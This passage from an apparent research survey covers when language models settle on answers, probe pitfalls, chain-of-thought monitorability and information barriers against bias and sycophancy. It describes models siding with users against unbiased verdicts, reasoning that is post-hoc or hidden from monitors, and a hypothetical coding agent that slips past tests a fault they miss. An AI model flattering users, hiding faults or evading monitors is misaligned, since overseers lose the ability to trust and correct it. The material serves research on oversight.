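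t* = the largest i for which A(i) ≠ A(i+1)

A model's forced answer may switch for a sentence or two and then switch back, so the researchers also computed a smoothed version, which counts a new answer only when it lasts for several sentences in a row. Across all their tasks, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32% of queries, and it wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change.

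That average covers very different tasks. The table gives the share of examples in which the smoothed answer never changed:

| Task | Qwen3-4B | GPT-OSS-20B, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing one tool from a fixed set | 98.8% | 96.1% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 67.0% | 63.6% |
| Writing a search query | 63.0% | 97.3% |
| Maths problems with a numeric answer | 23.5% | 14.6% |

Reasoning almost never changes which tool a model picks. This fits the finding by Esakkiraja and colleagues that a model's early tool decisions can be read from its activations. Reasoning usually does change the answer to maths problems, but about half of Qwen3-4B's reasoning came after the last change. Models settle later on harder questions, though still well before they stop writing. On three harder benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, between 32% and 67% of the reasoning came after the last change.

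A forced answer shows what the model would output if it had to stop, which may differ from what it has settled on. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that the added text pushes the model to commit to an answer it might have kept considering. They also measured only how the later text affects the final answer, so they may have missed other uses, such as helping the model with follow-up questions.

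### A definition of commitment

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, define commitment without a probe and without interrupting the model. At any point in a response, a language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, including phrases that state an answer. For each answer a, they add up the probabilities of a fixed list of such phrases y, given the text so far, s, and take the logarithm:

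S(a | s) = log Σ p(y | s)

For a yes-or-no question, the difference between the two scores shows which answer is ahead and by how much:

δ(s) = S(yes | s) − S(no | s)

Suppose a model partway through its reasoning has a 6% chance of stating "yes" next and a 0.6% chance of stating "no". Then δ = ln(0.06/0.006) ≈ 2.3, and "yes" has 91% of the two answers' combined probability, although the model will most likely write something else first.

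The onset is the first token at which software can identify the answer in the text. The commitment time is the earliest token before the onset at which |δ| is at least 2 (meaning the answer that is ahead has at least 88% of the shared probability) and that answer is the one the model eventually gives and stays ahead until the onset. The lead is the number of tokens from commitment to onset.

Zhang and colleagues measured this in Qwen3-4B-Instruct on questions about small sums, such as whether a + b + c + d is even, using a fixed format that ended in a verdict. The verdict appeared after 37–54 tokens on average, and the answer settled a mean of 17–31 tokens before it. Because the format required the model to fill in several lines before the verdict, the length of this lead is weak evidence about free reasoning. The measure tracks the answer the model will give, whether or not it is correct.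 In eight responses, the model committed early to a wrong answer.

The definition is precise, but it depends on the chosen phrases and can be applied only afterwards, because the last condition requires knowing that the lead didn't change. When the researchers steered the activations, they could shift δ locally but couldn't reliably change the answer the model went on to write.

### A probe may be reading the next word

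Han and colleagues raise a more basic problem with probes. A model that compares several candidates writes their names while reasoning. Just before it writes a name, its activations must contain the information needed to produce it. A probe that finds a candidate there may therefore be detecting the next word rather than the model's decision.

To separate the two, they trained two probes of the same kind on the same tokens, one to predict the candidate the model would mention next and the other to predict its final answer. They used DecisionDepth, a set of artificial puzzles with several candidates each, and kept only responses that ended correctly. They chose tokens from just before the model first named a wrong candidate, when it had not yet named the right one, so the next mention and the final answer always differed.

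Guessing has different success rates for the two probes. With K candidates, it finds the final answer 1/K of the time. The next mention is never the right answer, so a probe that had learned only to avoid the right answer would score 1/(K−1). Han and colleagues subtract these rates, averaged over the puzzles, to get the emission gap:

Δ = [accuracy on next mention − 1/(K−1)] − [accuracy on final answer − 1/K]

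| Model and task | Next mention (chance) | Final answer (chance) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) | 0.696 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) | 0.575 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, logic puzzles | 0.705 (0.211) | 0.166 (0.173) | 0.511 |

(On the logic puzzles, the model had sometimes already named the right answer.)

The probe for the next mention did far better than chance in every case. The probe for the final answer barely beat chance on DecisionDepth and fell just below it on the logic puzzles. The final answer became readable only when the model was about to write it. On DecisionDepth, the final-answer probe's accuracy was 0.182 at sixteen tokens before the answer appeared in the conclusion, 0.393 at four tokens before and 0.857 at one token before. Two tokens after the answer appeared, accuracy was back down to 0.389.

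A weak probe could also have produced these results, so Han and colleagues tested the probe by adding the right answer's representation to the activations at different strengths. The probe found the answer 97.5% of the time at full strength and 31.7% of the time at a tenth of that strength, still well above the 22.1% with nothing added. It would therefore have detected even a fairly faint answer in that form, but it might still miss an answer that the model represents differently.

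They also tested whether these activations control the model's output. Before the model named candidate B, they replaced its activations at one layer with those from just before it named a different candidate. The next name changed to that candidate 70% of the time, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without the replacement. They describe this test as exploratory, but it suggests that what a probe detects at these tokens can control the next word and have almost no effect on the final answer.

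### Where the final answer dominates

Han and colleagues also report a contrasting case. They ran Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions with its reasoning mode on, and applied the attention probe from Boppana and colleagues over all the text so far. At points where the next option letter in the text differed from the model's final choice, the probe for the next letter was 0.230 more accurate than always guessing the most common letter, and the probe for the final answer was 0.628 more accurate. The final answer was already readable before the model had referred to any option, with a gain of 0.402. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe's prediction matched the model's wrong answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time, so the probe was detecting the model's choice rather than solving the question independently.

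This setting is close to the one Boppana and colleagues studied, and the result supports their measurement. On multiple-choice questions that mostly test recall, a probe can read the final answer early, and the next word does not explain this. But the model, task, probe and choice of tokens all changed between the puzzles and MMLU, so nobody yet knows which change reversed the result. Han and colleagues tried to run both models on both tasks with the same method, but the probe for the next mention did not train properly on the puzzles.

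They conclude that a readable answer is not by itself evidence of a decision. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, the case for early settling also rests on forced answers, which do not depend on a probe and which matched the model's eventual choice from early in the reasoning. Han's objection is much harder to answer on tasks where researchers have only a probe, especially where the text keeps naming candidate answers.

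### Answers that appear only at the end

Some answers can't be read early by any method, because the model does not have them yet. Xu and colleagues followed their probe through tasks that need step-by-step work. On the odd-or-even counting task, which they call Parity, they took a reading after each digit the model had dealt with:

| Probability the probe gave the final answer | Fourth-last digit | Third-last | Second-last | Last |
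|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7-billion-parameter model trained on the task | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-32B | – | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.94 |

Guessing gives 0.50, so the probe could not predict the answer until the model reached the last digit. In another task, where the model follows links between points to check whether two are connected, the answer became readable only after the text had traced a complete path or loop. Xu and colleagues call this a "myopic horizon", meaning the activations support the next step or two but do not contain a plan for the whole solution.

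The rough early signal on simpler tasks was not a finished answer either. On almost every task, the probe's best early reading was less accurate than the answers Qwen3-32B gave without reasoning. Some of the difference from Boppana's results may come from the probes, since Xu's probes read one token at a time and Boppana's single-token probe also did badly. The choice of probe can't explain the results on Parity, where the model does no better than chance without reasoning.

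### Performative steps and the monitor

These findings matter for oversight because people increasingly rely on written reasoning to check what a model is doing. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models on seven benchmarks to see whether the text states an answer when the model commits to it internally. At each step, they estimated the probability of the correct answer from the model's activations and counted the model as committed if it was above 0.3. They then checked whether the text had stated the answer yet. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps.

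The researchers sorted 168,302 mismatches into overlapping types. The most common, at 58.0%, was a step that still read like deliberation but came after the estimate had stopped changing. Replacing the text of such steps with other text lowered accuracy by only 0.002, and replacing other steps lowered it more. Cutting the reasoning off at a step of this type left accuracy 0.078 higher than cutting it off at a random step. This is weaker evidence, because a random cut will often fall before the model has worked out the answer.

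Three language models given only the text usually failed to recognize these steps. They put 82% of the cases they inspected into another category, where the answer is fixed early and the text states it later. So they detected a problem with the timing but could not identify which steps no longer mattered.

Li and colleagues estimated commitment with the logit lens, which converts the activations of a middle layer directly into a prediction of the next token. Their estimate is therefore clearly open to Han's objection. A second method of reading the activations agreed with the logit lens on about 75% of steps, and a third on over 99%, but all three methods could still be picking up the next word.

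One of their results seems to contradict the idea that text is most informative when a task requires it. The more reasoning improved accuracy on a task, the less the timing of the text matched the model (r = −0.42). But the correlation depends heavily on ProsQA, a planning task where reasoning helps a lot and the match is very poor, and a rank correlation, which limits the influence of extreme values, was not significant. The measure also considers only when the answer appears in the text. A chain can contain every step the model needed even if the answer appears late, and a monitor checking for a dangerous plan needs the steps more than the timing.

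### Reasoning that a task requires

A model can perform only a fixed number of dependent steps in one forward pass. If choosing an action takes more steps than that, the model has to pass intermediate results through the tokens it writes, where a monitor can read them. If it takes fewer, the model can choose the action internally, and the text can contain anything, including a plausible argument for an action the model was going to take anyway.

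A coding agent reviewing a colleague's change can approve a bad one with a single word, and the reasoning around that word may be harmless. Hiding a fault that the tests will miss takes much more work, because the agent has to work out what the tests cover, find a gap, and write a fault that fits it. If the agent can't do all of this in one forward pass, some trace of the plan has to appear in the text. But this argument applies only to the steps of the plan. The agent may not need to work out its reason for hiding the fault, so the text may not show that reason. The argument also doesn't guarantee that a person can understand the text.

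The experiments above fit this. On GPQA-Diamond, where DeepSeek-R1 needed its reasoning, the monitor did about as well as the probe, but on MMLU it did much worse. Altering the text before Scalena's commitment boundary changed many answers because that text contained results the model had no other way to use.

### Measuring what monitors learn

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, had a language model grade written reasoning on legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output). The leading models they tested scored highly on both on hard benchmarks. The researchers point out that the method measures ordinary behaviour, not what happens when a model tries to evade a monitor. It also cannot detect post-hoc reasoning, because a complete argument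 for an already settled answer would get full marks for coverage.

Other tests check whether the text reveals what influenced the model. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes one from the evaluations that Guan and colleagues released in 2025. The tester changes something in the model's input, sees whether its behaviour changes, and checks whether a monitor can find a matching change in the reasoning. Guan and colleagues found that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor.

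A monitor can also learn a lot from a model's actions alone. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, therefore recommend reporting uplift, which is how much better a monitor does when it sees the reasoning as well as the actions. Uplift is one of five indicators they want AI companies to publish. They found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published some of the five but not all, and that the companies' different methods made comparison difficult.

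Monitoring seems to be getting harder, judging by what the companies did publish in 2026. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's report that its GPT-6 Astra, released in September, "shows a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models. OpenAI also reported that the set of tasks the model can do without written reasoning is "greatly expanded". The two findings are related, because a model that can do a task internally no longer needs to write out the reasoning that a monitor would read. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its past models, although it described the reasoning as still legible and informative, and Anthropic raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

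A change in architecture could have the same effect. Press reports said that GPT-6 Astra uses a "looped transformer", which lets the model reason more before it writes anything, but OpenAI has not clearly confirmed this. Training alone can also make the text less informative. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies badly specified rewards as one cause and lists other known ones, such as training a model against a monitor or accidentally letting the reasoning influence the grade.

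Outsiders often can't read the full reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of what AI companies' interfaces offered in May 2026, OpenAI returned only summaries of its models' reasoning. Anthropic could return the full text or a summary, depending on the setting, but left the reasoning out by default for some of its strongest models. A summary may omit the step a monitor needs, and outsiders who have only a summary can't cut the reasoning off after each sentence to see when the answer stops changing. Davies and Bearman put access to the raw reasoning for qualified outsiders first among their five indicators, because without it outsiders can't check the other four.

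## Telling a model to disregard a fact, and asking a copy that never saw it

Written reasoning can leave out what influenced an answer, so a developer worried about a particular influence may prefer to block it rather than look for it afterwards. The easy way is to tell the model to disregard a fact, such as a job applicant's gender. The alternative is an information barrier, which removes that fact from the question and sends the question to a separate model call that never saw the fact. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) compared the two approaches.

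People are bad at disregarding what they know. In studies of hindsight bias, people who have learned how something turned out misjudge what they would have thought beforehand, even when researchers tell them to avoid the error. Unlike a person, a language model can be asked the question in a fresh context that doesn't include the outcome.

### Distance from the blinded answer

Christian and Mazor used 65 scenarios that each call for a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. A yes always favours that person. They filled in each scenario template with every combination of two genders and four races (Asian, Black, Hispanic and white), which gave 520 prompts. Another 65 prompts, the blinded baseline, left out race and gender and referred to the person as "they".

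The scenarios came from a dataset that Tamkin and colleagues released in 2023. Christian and Mazor rebuilt it because 91% of the groups of prompts that should have differed only in race also had other differences in wording. For example, the original prompts described a 60-year-old military recruit as "elderly", "old" or "young", depending on the recruit's race and gender.

They tested Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and OpenAI's larger GPT-4.1. The models answered in one word, without a chain of thought. The response r is the difference between the logits of "yes" and "no", which are the raw scores a model turns into probabilities:

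r = logit(yes) − logit(no) = ln [p(yes) / p(no)]

A positive r favours "yes", and at r = 0 the two answers are equally likely. The distance from the baseline is the average size of the change that race and gender make:

distance = average of |r(full prompt) − r(blinded prompt)|

With no special instruction, the distance was 1.34 logits for Qwen, enough to move a probability of 50% to 79%, and 3.85 logits for GPT-4.1, enough to move it to 98%.

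Christian and Mazor then tried three instructions. One told the model not to discriminate, one told it to ignore race and gender, and one asked what it would have decided if it didn't know them. They also tried removing the information partway through a conversation. All four made the distance larger:

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| "Don't discriminate" | 2.48 | 4.85 |
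| "Ignore" | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| "If you didn't know" | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Redaction in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Asking directly for the blinded answer gave the worst approximation of it.

### Less group bias, but worse decisions

The three instructions partly reduced the bias between groups. Christian and Mazor measured the bias with a regression that predicts each response from the blinded response and the person's race and gender. Without them, both models favoured Black people, and Qwen also favoured women. Both models still favoured Black people under all three instructions, and Qwen's preference for women grew slightly under "ignore" and "if you didn't know".

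Group bias can fall while the distance rises because group bias compares people with each other, and the distance compares each person's result with the blinded one. Suppose a model's blinded response to a loan application is −1, meaning it would probably refuse. With race in the prompt, the response is 0.5 for a Black applicant and −0.5 for a white one. The gap between them is 1, and the average distance from −1 is also 1. If an instruction then moves the responses to 3.1 and 2.9, the gap falls to 0.2, but the average distance rises to 4. The model now treats the two applicants almost alike, but it approves a loan that it would probably have refused without knowing the applicant's race.

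Qwen's answers shifted toward yes under every instruction. For GPT-4.1, Christian and Mazor report a significant general shift only under "ignore", so much of its distance probably comes from responses that rose in some scenarios and fell in others. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 normally favoured male applicants by 0.67 logits, but when asked what it would have decided without knowing, it favoured female applicants by 1.95. Averaging over all the scenarios can hide such reversals.

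A large distance doesn't always mean a different decision. A move from 4 logits to 9 is large on this scale but only raises the probability of "yes" from 98% to 99.99%. The instructions also changed the wording of the prompt, while the 65 blinded prompts apparently kept the ordinary wording, so some of the extra distance may come from the new wording. Adding each instruction to the blinded prompts would show how much.

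### Redaction that comes too late

In the redaction test, the model first saw the full scenario. The user then asked it to rewrite the scenario without race or gender, and the researchers supplied a correct rewrite as the model's reply. Finally, the user asked the model to imagine it had never seen the original and to answer from the rewrite alone.

Race and gender no longer had a significant effect on the answers, so by that measure the redaction worked. But the answers were still much further from the baseline than with no instruction. GPT-4.1 leaned too far toward yes and Qwen too far toward no. Each model had a redacted version of the question, but its context still contained the original and a conversation about removing race and gender.

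### Giving the model a copy to ask

Christian and Mazor next gave each model a tool called "run_counterfactual_simulation". The model writes a prompt, the tool sends it to the same model in a fresh context, and the reply comes back into the conversation. They call this a self-call. The tool's description explained that it shows how the model would respond "without previous context", but nothing required the model to use it. These are the rates at which the models did:

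| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender absent | 0% | 1% |
| No instruction | 0% | 3% |
| "Don't discriminate" | 1% | 0% |
| "Ignore" | 30% | 24% |
| "If you didn't know" | 8% | 35% |

So the models used the tool in roughly the right situations, but even in those they usually answered without it. They made almost no self-calls when told not to discriminate, which is probably the instruction a developer would think of first.

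The models also leaked information to their copies. GPT-4.1 never stated race or gender outright, but it used gendered pronouns in 33% of its self-calls under "ignore" and 18% under "if you didn't know". Qwen used them in 78% and 65%, and it sometimes also stated the person's race or gender. Sometimes a model sent the scenario without the question, as though the copy could see the conversation. The separation depends on the text sent to the copy, and a model that had already seen the sensitive facts wrote that text.

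To find out what a correct self-call would achieve, the researchers wrote it themselves. They showed each model a conversation in which it had sent a properly redacted scenario and received a "yes" or a "no", and measured what it answered next. They combined the two cases according to how likely the copy was to give each answer:

p(yes) = p(copy says yes) · p(yes | copy said yes) + p(copy says no) · p(yes | copy said no)

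For example, if the copy answers yes 80% of the time, and the model answers yes 95% of the time after a yes from the copy and 10% of the time after a no, the final probability of a yes is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.78.

Both models followed the copy's answer in the vast majority of cases. Under all three instructions, the distance from the baseline was smaller than with no instruction, and no group had a significant advantage. The improvement depended on the researchers, who decided when to call the copy and what to send it. In a real system, the surrounding program would have to make both decisions.

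### Disputes in which the user is one of the parties

The second experiment tested sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with its user. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about when to wash the dishes, and made each party the user in turn. Every prompt contained both accounts in full. Only their order and the labels "my side" and "their side" changed, so a model that judged the content alone would support the same party whichever one was the user.

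Presenting one party to a dispute as the user raised support for that party by an average of 16.10 logits in Qwen and 9.34 in GPT-4.1, which multiplies the odds by about ten million for Qwen and eleven thousand for GPT-4.1. Qwen favoured the user in all 60 disputes, while GPT-4.1 favoured the other party in a minority of them. Instructions hardly helped with Qwen, whose bias stayed above 11 logits. Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore the user's identity, or to answer without knowing it, left a smaller but still significant bias. Telling it not to be sycophantic reversed the bias, to 5.94 logits against the user.

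For the blinded copy, the researchers replaced the labels with random letters, such as "Person D" and "Person Q". They again supplied the self-calls themselves, because Qwen almost never made one here and GPT-4.1's often left out information the copy needed. GPT-4.1 followed the copy's verdict 79% of the time and Qwen 85%. This left much less sycophancy than any instruction did, but a significant amount remained, because the models followed the copy more readily when it sided with the user:

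| Share of verdicts followed | Copy sided with the user | Copy sided with the other party |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 89% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 76% |

(Qwen's overall rate of 85% can't be an average of 94% and 89%, so the published figures for Qwen are inconsistent or cover different sets of cases.)

### What an override tells an overseer

When a model sides with its user without making a self-call, an overseer can't tell why. The model may have tried to set the user's identity aside and failed, as people do with hindsight, or it may have been able to give the unbiased answer but given the biased one anyway. Christian and Mazor argue that a self-call separates these cases because it puts the copy's verdict in the conversation, so the model no longer has to work out what it would have said without knowing who the user was. If the user has asked for exactly that answer and the model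 still gives a different one in the user's favour, it can't be because the model didn't know the unbiased answer. They call this knowing, or intentional, sycophancy.

A single override is weak evidence of bias toward the user. GPT-4.1 rejected 24% of the copy's verdicts that went against the user and 17% of those that favoured the user, so most of its overrides probably had nothing to do with flattery. The evidence for bias is the seven-point difference, which an overseer can detect only across many cases. Calling the bias "intentional" also goes further than the data. The user's identity is still in the context when the model gives its final answer, so it may influence that answer as it did before, while the copy's verdict influences it in the opposite direction. The overrides do show that the bias persists even when the unbiased answer is in the model's context.

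The record is still useful because it doesn't rely on the model's description of its own reasoning. An overseer can read the prompt sent to the copy, check it for leaks, and compare the copy's verdict with the final answer. The program that runs the tool can store all three, even if the model's developer releases only a summary of the model's reasoning.

Christian and Mazor also expect self-calls to stay informative as models improve. A more capable model can do more without writing anything down, but the copy it would have to predict is more capable too. This is plausible but untested. A model might guess a one-word verdict without fully simulating its copy.

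A stricter program could return the copy's answer without letting the model that saw everything override it. The hidden fact could then have no effect, provided that the redaction was complete. But there would be no overrides to examine, and if the fact turned out to matter, no later step could correct the answer.

### Filters that remove the fact first

Employers who use models to screen applicants can hide each applicant's name from the model. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 60 Japanese résumés and five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o. Each résumé appeared under twelve male and twelve female names. The models scored the résumés 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale under female names, a small but consistent gap. Telling the models to disregard name and gender made no meaningful difference, but a filter that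 replaced the name with a placeholder removed nearly the whole gap.

With the filter on, GPT-4o refused to answer 42% of the time. Hoffstedde and colleagues attribute the refusals to a clash with the model's own content safety filter. They also point out that hobbies and other details can reveal what a missing name would have. Similar instructions have also failed outside Japan. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), which reviews earlier hiring studies, cites a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which simple anti-bias prompts stopped working once the researchers added realistic context. The models in that experiment favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points in interview rates.

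Models that try to avoid using a person's race can also discard what that person said. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) tested how much weight models give a report when the prompt describes the person who made it. Where the gap was widest, the models treated the report as worthless 46% of the time when the reporter was Black and 9% of the time when the reporter was white. With no description, they did so in 13% of sessions. Deleting the description before calling the model removes this reason to discard the report.

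Using a fresh copy still requires deciding which facts to delete. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a training method that compares a model's reply with a fresh copy's reply to a neutral version of the same conversation. The model that writes the neutral version is instructed to keep identity details where they matter, as with medical risk factors or a question about discrimination. It is also instructed not to tell the copy to "ignore" anything that was removed, because that would hint at what was missing.

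### Deleting what the explanation leaves out

A developer may not know in advance which fact will distort an answer. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's own explanation to choose which facts to remove. The program asks the full question and collects an answer with an explanation. A helper model lists the facts in the question and deletes those the original model didn't credit in its explanation. The program then puts the shortened question to the original model in a fresh context and returns only the new reply. For example, if the model explains a hiring choice without crediting gender, the helper deletes gender from the question before the model chooses again.

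One experiment compared the removal method with an instruction to ignore the user's opinion, using multiple-choice questions in which the user mentions a preferred option. Among the answers that this hint had changed, the score measured how often the explanation named the hint, with 1 meaning always. Without the instruction, Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.225 and Gemma-4-12B scored 0.120. With it, they scored 0.019 and zero. So when the hint still changed the answer, a monitor reading the explanation would almost never see the hint mentioned. The removal method scores 1 by construction, because the final call receives the hint only if the explanation credits it.

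The instruction did help on a broader measure, the correlation between how much each part of the question affects the answer and how often the explanation cites that part as a reason. For Qwen3.5-9B, the instruction raised the correlation from 0.27 to 0.48, and removal raised it to 0.87. On questions designed to bring out social stereotypes, with no planted hint, removal raised the correlation from 0.62 to 0.82 for Gemma but hardly changed it for Qwen3.5-9B. Qwen's explanations cited different facts on different runs, so the program kept deleting different facts. These are all measures of faithfulness. The method makes an answer fit its explanation, but the answer can still be wrong.

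### Text that happens to be in the context

Christian and Mazor tested older models that gave one-word answers, but newer models have a similar weakness. In *Reading Too Much into Context*, Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) studied passive exposure, in which a model reads material it isn't told to use. They gave eight models 24 everyday choices between a more cautious and a less cautious option. In one, an arts centre has a new way of folding greeting cards and can try it on ten sets first or use it on all eighty. Before the question, the model read an invented report about unrelated industrial workshops where new procedures had either failed or run smoothly.

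On average, the models chose the less cautious option 43% of the time when given no report. A report of failures lowered this by 25 percentage points, and a report of success raised it by 25. GPT-5.6 Sol dropped from 50% to almost zero after reading about failures.

This may not be a mistake, since other people's bad experiences with new procedures are some reason for caution. Zheng and colleagues therefore added a test with a right answer, in which the model had to choose the cheapest product that met a list of requirements. In one case, charger A costs A$49 and meets them all, while charger B costs A$44 but lacks the required power. Customer reviews covered only things like packaging and the tone of customer service. Praise for the wrong product or criticism of the right one raised the probability of a wrong choice from 9% to 20%, averaged over five open models. Criticism of the wrong product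 also made the models more likely to choose it, almost as much as praise did, so mentioning a product seems to have had more effect than the opinion expressed about it.

Reminders helped only partly. In the five open models, a sentence asking them to critically evaluate external information reduced the effect of the failure reports by about 37%, from 14.1 points to 8.9, but the effect of the success reports rose slightly, from 21.5 points to 22.9. Asking the models to remain objective reduced the influence of opposing Reddit opinions by 15–20%.

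Even the 37% is less of an improvement than it looks. Zheng and colleagues also gave the reminder to models that had read no report, and it made those models more cautious too:

| Share choosing the less cautious option | No reminder | Reminder |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 42.7% | 34.2% |
| Report of failures | 28.6% | 25.4% |
| Effect of the report, in points | −14.1 | −8.9 |

The gap narrowed because the models that had read nothing moved toward the ones that had read about failures, which themselves became more cautious. Zheng and colleagues call this "baseline-induced pseudo-robustness". A smaller effect can look like better use of information when the baseline has moved. The loan example was misleading in the same way, because the gap between applicants shrank while the decisions about both got worse.

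In Qwen3-32B, the only model the researchers tested with reasoning, turning on thinking mode increased the effect of the success reports from 31 to 55 points. The researchers read 48 of its chains of thought, and all of them used the report to support the recommendation. Of these, 25 contained a caveat that the report had limited relevance, then relied on it anyway. A monitor could see the report's influence in these chains, but a monitor looking for a sensible caveat would also find one in those 25.

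Labelling the report as tool output instead of a user document did not reliably remove its effect either. Zheng and colleagues suggest separating the search for information from the decision. One call would gather the facts relevant to the user's criteria and record their sources. A second call, in a fresh context, would decide from those facts alone. For the chargers, the second call would get the prices and specifications but no reviews. (Other systems similarly separate an image from the text about it.) Zheng and colleagues haven't tested this design, and they warn that the gathering call could omit or distort relevant facts. That call will also have read the reviews, so they could affect which facts it passes on.

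### Facts the copy already knows

Even a fresh context can't remove what the model learned in training. This matters when researchers test forecasting on past events by telling a model to use only what people knew before a certain date. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models about 470 forecasting questions with this instruction. Some of the events happened before the models' training data ended, and the rest happened afterwards, so the models didn't know those outcomes.

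The instruction closed 48% of the gap between the two sets. If it had worked fully, the models would have done equally well on both. The later questions might just have been harder, so the researchers also compared two models on the same questions about events in late 2024. They used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), for which lower is better. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose data ended earlier, scored 0.204, although the two did about equally well on events that neither could have known.

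Reading the reasoning models' chains of thought would not have exposed the problem, because nearly 99% of them contained no reference to anything after the cutoff date. Yet these models had a larger gap than the others. A blinded copy would have the same knowledge as the original, so a barrier would require a different model whose training ended before the event.

### Reasoning written backward from a visible answer

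Sometimes the fact a model should disregard is the answer itself. Developers often have questions with good answers but no worked reasoning, and they ask a model to write the missing steps so that they can train another model on them. The first model sees the answer as it writes, but the second will have to reason without it.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how strongly a visible answer steers such reasoning. One measure counts words in the reasoning that come from the answer and not from the question. Another asks how much easier the answer is to predict after reading the reasoning. The most direct one, trajectory anchoring, uses entropy, H, a measure of the model's uncertainty about its next token. It is the average drop in that uncertainty when the model can see the answer A as well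 as the question Q and the reasoning so far, R:

anchoring = average of [H(next token | Q, R) − H(next token | Q, A, R)]

A value near zero means that knowing the answer hardly helps to predict the next step.

They compared a neutral request with two instructions not to reveal the answer until the end, one of them more forceful. They also tried a method of their own. In this, the model first writes a skeleton, a list of steps such as "calculate the ratio" with no actual values, and then writes out the reasoning from it. In a further version, they trained the writing model to produce these skeletons reliably. The table gives the anchoring (multiplied by 100) in reasoning by a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It also gives the accuracy of a separate model, Qwen3-8B, on the AIME 2025 maths competition after training on reasoning that a much larger model had written in each way:

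| How the model wrote the reasoning | Trajectory anchoring | AIME accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Answer withheld | 2.3 | – |
| Answer visible, neutral request | 31.5 | 33.3% |
| Told not to reveal the answer | 34.7 | 35.0% |
| Told so more forcefully | 34.7 | 33.3% |
| Skeleton first | 22.8 | 40.0% |
| Skeleton first, trained writer | – | 44.2% |

The instructions slightly reduced the number of words the model took from the answer but increased the anchoring. Peng and colleagues compare this to trying not to think of a white bear, where checking for the forbidden thought keeps it in mind. That comparison may be too strong, because the instructions barely raised the anchoring when they repeated the measurement on Qwen3-8B, and an increase they had found with an earlier measure did not replicate. It is safer to conclude only that using slightly fewer of the answer's words did not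 free the reasoning from the answer.

The skeleton did better on every measure, but it doesn't fully block the answer's influence, because the model can see the answer both when it writes the skeleton and when it fills it in. The skeleton removed about 30% of the difference in anchoring between a visible and a withheld answer. Qwen3-8B scored 70% on AIME, a maths competition, before any of this training, and every trained version scored lower. Peng and colleagues attribute part of that loss to training data that contained little maths.

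For some purposes, showing the model an answer can work better than withholding it. On ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests, training on reasoning written without seeing an answer gave a score of 45.2, and picking the best of three attempts raised it to 46.7. Training on reasoning written from a visible answer gave 44.0 with the neutral request, 48.2 with a skeleton and 55.1 with the trained writer. A strong model had improved the visible answers over several rounds. Withholding these answers keeps them from steering the reasoning, but it also removes any useful information they contain.

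## A witness that sees only the image and an arbiter that sees everything

A program that consults a blinded copy stages the work, by splitting one task into ordered steps, and isolates one of the steps, by withholding some information from it. If the answers improve, either change could be responsible. In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, Lai and Huang (2026) separated the two by running the same pair of steps with and without an information barrier. Their models answered questions about an image with a caption that could be false.

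Some forensic laboratories impose a similar order on human examiners. *Biased and Biasing* describes a procedure called linear sequential unmasking, in which examiners study the evidence before they see the suspect's reference material, so that the material doesn't influence what they find.

### One image through two calls

Lai and Huang built 998 cases. Half use images from WHOOPS!, a collection of AI-generated scenes that defy common sense, and half use ordinary photographs as a control. For each unusual image, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote a question with an obvious everyday answer. It also wrote the answer that the image actually shows and several captions, including a false one that describes the scene people would expect.

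One question is about a sweetener for coffee. The image shows salt, but the false caption mentions sugar. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 received both together, with an instruction to prioritize the image if they conflicted, and answered "sugar".

The staged version uses two calls. The first, the witness, receives the image and the question but not the caption. Its prompt asks for an objective description and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The second call, the arbiter, receives the question, the caption and the witness's report W, and writes the final answer A:

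W = model(image, question)

A = model(question, caption, W)

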